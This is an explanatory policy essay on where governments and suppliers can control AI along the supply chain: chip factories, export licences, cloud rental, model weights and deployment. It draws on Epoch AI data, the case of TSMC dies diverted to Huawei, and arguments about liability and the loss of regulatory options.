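# Upstream and downstream control points in the AI supply chain

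## The AI supply chain and its six control points

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations whose chips, computing power, data and models go into an AI system before it reaches a user. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. To map this network, they ran searches on 36 makers of large AI models, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links.

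The network is too large for anyone to supervise evenly, but among companies, the best-connected tenth hold about 80% of the links. Cen and colleagues estimate how many equally connected companies would produce the concentration they observe. They get about 18 for chips and computing hardware, a field of 740 companies, compared with about 28 out of 1,204 for models and about 38 out of 559 for data. These figures are rough because they count publicly reported relationships, not money, and the search started from model makers. By this measure, hardware is still the narrowest part of the network.

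A control point is a place in the chain where someone can observe, permit, refuse or stop an activity. There is no agreed list. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts possible interventions by seven kinds of actor: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. The primer uses "enabling platforms" to mean marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks, through which a plan made with AI reaches the physical world or a mass audience. It sorts by role because one company can play several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells products built on them.

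That list suits a legislator deciding whom to regulate. To trace an item as it changes hands, it helps to separate making a chip from selling it, and holding a model from selling access to it. Data suppliers and platforms are then outside the path, which leaves six control points.

| Control point | Who acts there | What changes hands | Nearest stage in Curl and Rozenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Chip designers, chip factories, makers of factory machines | Machines, designs, finished chips | Chip designers and manufacturers |
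| First sale | Chip sellers, server makers, resellers | Chips and servers | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Rental | Cloud providers | Computing time | Cloud computing providers |
| Model weights | Model developers | Nothing, unless the developer shares the file or a thief takes it | Model developers |
| Hosted access | Developers and cloud companies | Requests and answers | Model developers |
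| Use | Deployers and users | A product, a decision or an action | Application deployers, end users |

### From the factory to the user

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, points out that the ability to write working computer code is very valuable to honest programmers but also helps people create malware.

Training and running large models takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations very quickly. Few companies design them. *AI Chip Sales*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Most designers own no chip factory and send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips to order. For advanced chips, the foundry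 is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The leading foundries need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95% and TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%, though the works they cite on this concentration date from 2021 and 2022.

Chips are then sold, either in machines built by server makers or through resellers that supply buyers too small or too remote to deal with the designer. The number of these middlemen is much less clear than the number of designers, but the largest buyers are easy to name. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's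 AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, from Chinese internet companies to university laboratories, owned the remaining 29%, and chips sold to this group are probably the most likely to pass through several middlemen.

Governments often intervene at the point of sale. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, and it can restrict who may use the item and for what. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant licences for AI chips. Re-export, which means shipping an item from one foreign country to another, can also require a US licence. For example, a foreign distributor that lawfully buys American servers may need a licence to send them to a third country, even if no American is involved. The US government announced its first export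 controls on advanced AI chips in late 2022 and has revised them several times since.

Many organisations that use AI chips own none and instead rent computing time over a network from a cloud provider. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, followed by Oracle, CoreWeave and many smaller firms. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, still rent most of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error on both. One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

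So a register of chip owners would be a poor guide to who is building AI, and a register of the famous developers would not show where most of the chips are. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers it follows (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6 million H100e. By then manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million, of which perhaps 16 million were running, on Epoch AI's assumption that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. The five developers therefore accounted for less than half of the working hardware.

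An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training uses computing time to produce a file of these weights, with an algorithm adjusting them each time the model makes a mistake. The first stage, pre-training, requires the most computing. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then uses less computing to refine the model for particular tasks, such as writing code.

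Running a trained model, called inference, means using its fixed weights to compute an answer to a request. Serving a mass market takes a great deal of computing power. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run models and the other half for research and training. But running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it did, and anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it.

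Roughly one or two dozen organisations can train models at this level. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models, made by twelve developers, that each took at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, a threshold that also appears in the EU's AI Act. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and the number has very likely grown since.

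The developer now decides whether to publish the model's weights for download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them, which makes it closed. Outsiders can only send requests to a closed model. Researchers have proposed many finer grades of openness, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for the open-weight label: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by training the model a little further.

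If the developer keeps the weights, customers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a machine the provider runs. They pay by use or by subscription and receive only the model's answers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes these customers as relatively captive, since they depend on whatever the service offers and on a platform that changes quickly. Developers sell API access themselves, and cloud companies resell their models. Hosting companies also offer open-weight models through APIs, so the developer is not always involved.

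One buyer can appear at several of these points. Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia had government permission to sell its H200 chip in China. They also report that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models under a commercial licence from Microsoft Azure.

The product comes last in the chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, web access, content filters and other software. A firm can build or use a system without having trained a model. For example, a software company might sell a coding assistant, and a bank might use it to maintain its payment systems. There are certainly thousands of such firms, and probably many more. There are even more end users, with around a billion for OpenAI's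 products alone.

The terms for the parties at this end of the chain are confusing because "deployer" has several meanings. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and a "deployer" puts it to use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find this distinction unhelpful. They use "deployer" only for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose, call the next party the "user", and add a "recipient", who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. In a broader sense, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public, often without having built the model. This definition covers both the middle firm and the business user, so the software company and the bank are both deployers.

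### Three aims of control

Arguments about whether a control works are often unproductive because the two sides want it to do different things. Curl and Rozenshtein ask lawmakers to name the harm before they pick a target, and list six families of harm, from misinformation to security threats. A coarser division by purpose is enough for judging control points along the chain.

If a government wants to deny a rival state advanced AI, or at least delay it, success depends on the rival's total capacity. The policy still mostly works if smugglers move a few thousand chips out of a planned million.

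Preventing misuse means stopping particular people from doing particular things, such as writing malware or designing a weapon. A single leak may defeat this effort. Context also matters far more, because a request to find flaws in software can come from its owner or from an attacker.

Assigning responsibility for harm means ensuring that an identifiable party had a duty to prevent it and must answer for it. This is difficult because knowledge is divided among the parties in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their model's limits but have little idea how people will use it. Deployers adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of weaknesses already found further up the chain. Holding any one of them solely responsible makes it liable for things it could not see or control.

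Controlling chip sales is a very effective way to deny AI to a rival country, but it largely fails to prevent misuse. Denial is practical because there are few sellers, officials can count the chips, and they don't need to catch or sue anyone in the rival country. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly argue that courts need a defendant within reach, whereas control of concentrated infrastructure can work even when the final user is out of reach. Export limits are poorly targeted at misuse because chips are a general-purpose input, so the limits hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. They also don't stop fraudsters from using a chatbot, since subscribing to one doesn't require a licence. A chip shortage would hinder misuse that itself takes a great deal of computing power, but this exception shrinks as developers learn to get the same ability out of less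 hardware.

### The first transfer

A transfer happens when a chip, computing time, a model or its output passes from one party to another, by sale, rental, publication or theft. Leverage is the practical power to change what the recipient then does with it. One might suspect that leverage collapses at the first transfer, because a government can block a chip sale or set terms beforehand, but afterwards the chip is in someone else's building, perhaps in another country, where those terms are hard to enforce.

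Published weights seem to support this. Rented computing power seems to count against it, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once. The meaning of "first" is also somewhat unclear. Selling a chip transfers the chip, but whoever later trains weights on it holds something new and decides separately whether to share it. A government that has lost all control over the hardware may still have some control over the model, or over the firm that builds it into a product.

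A transfer can weaken control in two ways that are easily confused. The supplier may no longer be able to reach what it handed over, or so many parties may come to hold it that nobody can watch them all, even where the law still applies to each. A control might survive one of these losses and fail under the other. Testing the suspicion therefore means asking, at each of the six points, what a supplier or government could do the day before the transfer, what it can still do the day after, and whether the difference matters for its aim.

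## What decides whether control survives a transfer

How much leverage a supplier or government keeps after a transfer depends mostly on the answers to six questions.

- Can the recipient copy the thing? Someone who buys one chip has one chip. Someone who obtains a model's weights can make a thousand copies, and taking back the original then achieves nothing.
- Can anyone see who holds it? Officials can't act against a holder they don't know about, and a large data centre is far easier to find than a file on a disk.
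- Can the supplier withdraw access? A cloud provider can, but a chip seller would need the help of a court.
- Does the holder still need supplies or service? If a machine needs spare parts that only its maker sells, the maker keeps some leverage until the holder learns to do without them.
- Is there a substitute? Refusing to supply something achieves little if the buyer can get nearly the same thing elsewhere.
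- How many actors must someone watch? A small agency can get to know five companies well, but not five thousand.

How much each answer matters depends on the aim. If a single leak would defeat it, copying matters more than everything else combined. If the aim is to slow down a rival, substitutes probably matter most, because a country that can make its own good chips loses little when foreigners stop selling to it.

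### What a chip sale gives away

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. It attributes four properties to computing power. Computing power is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that someone can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in a few firms. The middle columns below give the paper's ratings, and the last column adds what happens to each property when someone sells a chip.

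| Property | Computing power | Trained model | Effect of selling a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Weaker if the chips end up in small or hidden sites |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Passes to the buyer |
| Quantifiability | High | Low | World total still known, individual holdings less so |
| Concentrated supply | High | High | Unchanged for new chips |

A sale weakens excludability most. As Sastry and colleagues explain, whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Selling the chip passes that power to the buyer, while a cloud provider that rents it out keeps that power. This is why renting and buying can look very different to a regulator even when they seem much the same to a customer.

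Chips are easier to detect when many of them are in one place. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. A cluster that size is hard to hide, but a single server isn't. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its owner runs there, since most do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

Reselling chips does not change how many exist, so a count taken at the factory remains useful. But officials gradually lose track of how many each owner has, unless resellers must report each transfer. Control based on concentrated supply survives best, because a buyer who wants next year's chips must go back to the same few sellers, and a government can punish past violations by blocking future deliveries.

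Very little of this applies to a trained model once its weights are public. Copying the weights then costs almost nothing, and the remaining controls are intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, all of which work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

### Three small models

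The simple arithmetic models below illustrate how differently control can fail for chips and for files. Their inputs are invented, except for the growth rates in the last model.

Suppose a batch of chips passes through a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and a final buyer, and each handler obeys the rules with probability c. If their decisions are independent, the expected share still under control after n handovers is c^n. With c at 95%, that share is about 81% after four handovers and 60% after ten, and it drops below half at the fourteenth. Cutting the number of handovers from four to two helps about as much as raising c from 95% to 97.5%. Either change leaves about 90% of the chips under control.

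Independence between transfers is a strong assumption. If one smuggler arranges the whole route, the same chips escape control at every step, and in the extreme case 95% stay under control however long the chain is. The estimate can also be too high, because smugglers look for the worst handlers, so c may be far below average for the chips they want. Still, a government that only wants to keep a rival behind can accept 81%.

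A copyable file becomes harder to control as more organisations hold it. Suppose that n organisations each have a copy, and each leaks it with probability p over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1-(1-p)^n. With p at 1% and 100 holders, that is about 63%. One leak is enough to lose control, because everyone who receives the file can copy it again.

If ten holders each run a 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is a little under 10%. With 100 holders it is 63%, and each would have to cut its own risk tenfold, to 0.1%, to bring the chance back under 10%. Extra years have the same effect as extra holders, so if ten organisations each run a 1% risk every year, the chance of a leak within ten years is also 63%.

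The independence assumption probably overstates this danger. Holders often use the same software or contractors, so leaks would tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one leak for a given p. If all 100 holders would leak together or not at all, that chance would be only 1%. However, a weakness that all holders share is a more attractive target, which raises p.

The last model concerns chips that have already leaked. If their number stays fixed, their share of the world total halves each time that total doubles. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly 6× in 2023, and a possible further slowdown is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3× a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it covered the years since 2022 and so included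 the 2023 surge.

Both figures describe new sales, but dilution depends on the total stock, which tripled in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so 2.5× a year is a reasonable guess for the next few years if the trend holds.

Suppose that 200,000 H100e had leaked by the end of 2025, equal to 1% of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold. With no further leaks, the share would fall to 0.4% after one year, 0.16% after two and about 0.06% after three. Worn-out chips hardly affect the result. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its totals because, with growth this fast, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock.

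The assumption that leaks stop is doubtful. If smugglers take 1% of every year's output, the leaked share stays at 1%. Even if the share shrinks, the 200,000 H100e can still do as much computing as on the day they leaked, and better algorithms can get more out of that computing.

### Where the demand goes

None of these models includes how buyers respond when a control works. A company that can't buy chips may rent them. If it can't rent them either, it may download an open-weight model or pay for access to a closed one. This is displacement, in which closing one control point moves demand to another.

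Curl and Rozenshtein see the danger as early as the chip stage, where built-in restrictions could push buyers towards more open products from other countries. Export controls give the targeted country a reason to invest in its own chip industry, and its researchers a reason to find methods that need less computing, although some analysts think the fear about home-grown chips is overblown. Similarly, where it is easy to set up a business, rules that bind only established firms may send customers to less scrupulous ones.

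How much displacement matters depends on how good the substitutes are, which differs greatly between hardware and models. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but national figures also show a large gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

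Finished models have much closer substitutes. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Anyone who can't get the chips to train a model therefore has a fairly good alternative if they only want to use one. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governing AI while it runs, reports an argument that efficient open-weight models have made controls on computing power partly obsolete, because users no longer have to go through a handful of cloud providers. The qualifier "partly" seems right, because a model that is six months behind is good enough for many fraudsters but not much use to a state that wants to lead, and serving millions of people still takes a great many chips.

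Displacement can help the regulator. When buyers move from purchase to rental, the provider can see who they are and cut them off. Displacement weakens control when buyers move to a point that is harder to control than the one that closed.

### Blunt rules and precise rules

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the further upstream a rule applies, the blunter it is. A chip seller knows almost nothing about what a customer will do in two years, and even a model developer can't easily tell a phishing email from marketing copy. A downstream platform can ban the use of its AI tools for political advertisements without restricting other political speech. They therefore prefer upstream rules for harms that are recognisable without much context, such as child sexual abuse material, and downstream rules for harms that depend on context, such as misinformation, because what looks like misinformation may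 be satire.

Sastry and colleagues also worry that controlling access to chips is a blunt tool. Deciding who gets chips requires knowing reliably, in advance, who will do harm with them, and most users have a mix of purposes.

Precise controls also require someone to monitor how the technology is used. According to *Beyond Training*, identity checks suit a cloud provider with a few large customers who commit to long training jobs. They suit a hosted model much less well, because its provider receives an enormous number of small requests, many of them generated by software. Heavier fines won't help much if most violations go unnoticed. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which finds that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and they conclude that money spent on detection may do more good than higher penalties.

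Downstream rules also miss some harms altogether. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons. A model runs on so little hardware that regulators can't realistically find every copy, and the damage may occur far from where the model runs, as when a model helps design a virus and the design then circulates. They conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that computing power is the most practical thing to track.

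This is convincing for large training runs, but it leaves out people who misuse a stolen or published model on a few chips. Their operations are too small to detect with upstream controls and too well hidden to detect with downstream ones.

When several parties could have prevented a harm, one approach in tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) is to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this to an AI system that gives a user plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which was cheapest. As a starting point, they suggest holding developers and deployers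 liable for unpredictable failures and users liable for deliberate misuse. For content that is harmful in any context, they suggest holding everyone in the chain liable together.

The principle is helpful, but the cheapest avoider may be out of reach. An anonymous fraudster could most easily prevent the fraud, by not committing it, but a court may be unable to find the fraudster. A transfer can also change who the cheapest avoider is. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can retrain the model or withhold it. Afterwards, prevention falls to those who run the downloaded copies or to potential victims.

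### Could governments lose the option altogether?

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

The argument starts from a plan in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

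Barnett then describes 15 developments that would make this plan harder or impossible, in four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, limits on training stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or political obstacles arise. Barnett judges four of the 15 to be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The last five are continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient ways to build AI, and the development, the release and the autonomous spread of dangerous models. All five involve ideas or files, which people can copy, while losing track of chips is rated only "difficult" to reverse.

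Much of the argument rests on the fact that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. An ordinary training run leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a dangerous model that its developer never released would therefore require monitoring of hardware that could run it. That is a far bigger job than monitoring training, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

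Barnett stresses the absolute number of untracked chips over their share of the world stock. Suppose that 100,000 H100s are enough for a dangerous training run. A plan to prevent such runs could then fail if 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100e were untracked, or 0.2% of a stock of 50 million. As the stock grows, a fixed number of smuggled chips becomes a smaller share of it. This helps a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but not one that wants to prevent every dangerous training run.

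The five largest owners' growing share in Epoch AI's ownership figures may make tracking easier, but the 29% held by everyone else is still almost six million H100e. Even if the smaller owners' share was still 37% at the end of 2024, as it was early that year, their holdings more than doubled over the following year.

Most of that hardware isn't hidden, and untracked chips threaten the plan only if they can work together. Sastry and colleagues' power figures imply that 100,000 H100s in one place would draw almost 130 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal. A cluster of 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts and might pass for an ordinary factory. A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites, and Barnett points to companies and smaller groups that keep publishing better methods for this. For now, large sites are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI has no power to inspect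 anything, yet its data-centre explorer covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in 86 places.

The limit on training is more fragile than the tracking. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by between 3× and 60× a year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and that inspectors can find any cluster of more than 100. At 3× a year, a cluster too small to find could train that model in a little over six years, and at 60× in about 20 months. A ban would probably slow this progress, because researchers use large experiments to find better algorithms, but nobody knows by how much. The plan therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, and research is much harder to inspect.

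Barnett's most vulnerable assumption may be that no current model is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett defines the term very broadly, to include any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. Since AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research, the assumption gets harder to defend with each release. If it is already false, the promise that people could keep using today's models unmonitored is false too.

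Barnett admits that nobody can say where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as counting chips and keeping the machines that make them in few countries. It is a weaker argument for more burdensome measures, because a point of no return that nobody can locate could justify almost any measure at almost any time. Barnett also proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud providers. That would use displacement to the regulator's advantage, but it would also concentrate more power in a few large companies, which is one of the risks that Sastry and colleagues list for this kind of policy.

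The window is also narrow. Barnett accepts that the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability. A plan that a single secret training run can defeat is like the file with 100 holders, while most export policy is like the chain of handlers.

Even for Barnett's purpose, starting late would still have some use. Barnett considers new chips, which come from a handful of factories, much easier to track than chips already sold. If the stock of chips grows 2.5× a year, chips made from now on will be 84% of it in two years. Today's chips will be the other 16%, but a dangerous training run might need only a small fraction of them.

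## Chip factories and the machines inside them

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon joined together in a process called packaging. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and a layer called an interposer carries the wiring between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. Only a few companies can make the logic dies, make the memory or do the packaging at the leading edge, so a government can intervene at several points before a chip is finished.

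The narrowest point is lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines make their light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and each machine has over 100,000 parts, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by McGuire (2025), a former US official who worked on these controls. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still print most layers of every modern chip, and only Dutch and Japanese companies make the ones that China needs for advanced chips. Factories also need machines to etch, coat, clean and inspect wafers. Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

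The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit into the same area. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process at TSMC. SMIC, China's leading foundry, mass-produces chips in the 7-nanometre class, at about half the density, according to Epoch AI. McGuire estimates that a factory equipped only with Chinese machines could probably make 90-nanometre chips, which the industry first sold in 2004.

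### Licences on the machines

In 2018 the US government put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, on the Entity List, a BIS register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The company nearly went out of business. A year later the Dutch government agreed not to export EUV machines to China. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 but kept granting licences to supply it with equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. BIS introduced much broader controls in October 2022 and strengthened them in 2023 and 2024.

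The American controls now have four layers. McGuire's comparison shows that the Dutch and Japanese rules match only some of them.

| What the rule restricts | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced machines, to anyone in China | Blocked | Blocked, but some DUV machines capable of advanced work remain off the list |
| All other machines, to advanced Chinese factories | Blocked | Only certain advanced machines blocked |
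| Servicing at those factories | Blocked | Largely allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of these firms | Allowed, except parts specially designed for listed machines |

The United States also claims authority over machines made abroad. In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign machines that contain any American content or a single chip made with American equipment. In practice, that includes every machine on the market. But BIS exempted 33 allied countries, including the two that matter most, Japan and the Netherlands.

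These gaps are large. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five big suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. McGuire adds that China bought 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML that year, about 70% of the number the company sold worldwide, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Some of this was stockpiling. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that allied governments often match new American rules six months late or never, which gives Chinese firms time to order years' worth of machines. When controls apply factory by factory, a company can also buy a machine for an older production line and move it to a 7-nanometre one. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects a pending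 US bill to close this route.

### Whose design is the factory making?

Export controls also apply to a foundry's output. A Chinese company that can't buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and pay TSMC to make it, so US rules require a licence if the chip exceeds set performance limits. But the foundry may not know what a chip is for or who will receive it.

Huawei obtained TSMC logic dies even after a US blacklisting cut it off from TSMC. After the blacklisting, TSMC made a large number of dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and these turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Reverse engineering revealed the match, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, notified the authorities and maintained that it had followed the rules. In mid-2025 it was still under investigation and faced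 a possible fine of more than $1 billion. A later teardown of Huawei's next processor, the 910C, also found TSMC dies, along with Korean memory.

Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that over two million dies were shipped to several Huawei shell companies. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. According to Blablová and Rahman's performance figures, a 910B has about 38% of the computing power of an H100, so 2.9 million working dies would amount to 1.1 million H100e. That is more than 5% of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

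The diverted dies could in principle have supplied all of Huawei's Ascend processors for 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so those processors needed roughly two million dies. However, SMIC was also making some dies, and packaging ruins a share of any batch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to prevent this in October 2023, when it told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the warning failed. Some chips with fewer transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a more powerful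 chip. Contracts could forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and a foundry that did study it might still misjudge the chip's performance.

The new rule, known as the foundry due diligence rule, took effect in January 2025. It reverses the burden of proof: BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, wherever in the world it is going, and the foundry needs a licence unless it can use one of three routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) describes them:

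- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and verifies the number of transistors.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number.

This is a sensible change because it relies less on what a customer says about a chip and more on what someone in the factory can check. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and the packager can confirm the transistor count. The designer route still depends on trust, so BIS limited authorised status to designers that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and no ultimate parent in an embargoed country. These designers must also supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. Since April 2026 they have had to apply for full approval, and their temporary status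 runs out 180 days after they apply.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List at the same time, citing a risk of diversion to Huawei. Eight months later, Patel and colleagues still believed that Huawei was getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. They had no proof for the switches, but the suspicion is reasonable, since every chip made for Huawei in Taiwan frees capacity at SMIC for AI processors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS again narrowed the routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised.

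### What the seller keeps

A foundry has strong leverage over future supply but almost none over chips it has already delivered. TSMC could stop supplying Sophgo at once, but it could not disable the dies it had already shipped, and Huawei kept building processors from that stock through 2025.

Selling a chipmaking machine gives away more than selling chips, because the buyer can use it to make chips for years, but it also leaves the seller with more leverage because the machine needs regular maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff inside customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, ASML earned €2.76 billion from maintaining and upgrading installed machines in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its revenue.

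The best evidence of how much losing this service would hurt China comes from 2022, when US toolmakers stopped all maintenance, on site and online, at advanced Chinese factories. YMTC, which makes storage memory, lost both American machines and the servicing of those it already had, but it kept operating. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay critical of the controls, reports that YMTC now manages with etching and coating machines from the Chinese firms AMEC and Naura, and that its third factory will reportedly use only domestic equipment. McGuire says that SMIC's most advanced site, also cut off from American technology, has expanded and improved its yields (the share of dies that work).

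We can't infer from either case what would happen if ASML left. Both companies kept access to allied suppliers, and American firms mostly make the kinds of machine for which China has the best replacements. McGuire believes China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but may be able to maintain its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future with ASML's help. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would all stop working within a year.

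ChinaTalk is more doubtful. The engineers who service these machines in China are mostly Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors, so they could carry on under a new employer. Parts are a harder problem because the lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, and there is already a busy trade in unauthorised parts. In 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, similarly saw no point in restricting routine work that Chinese companies could do themselves, and wanted allies to withhold service on key components instead (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

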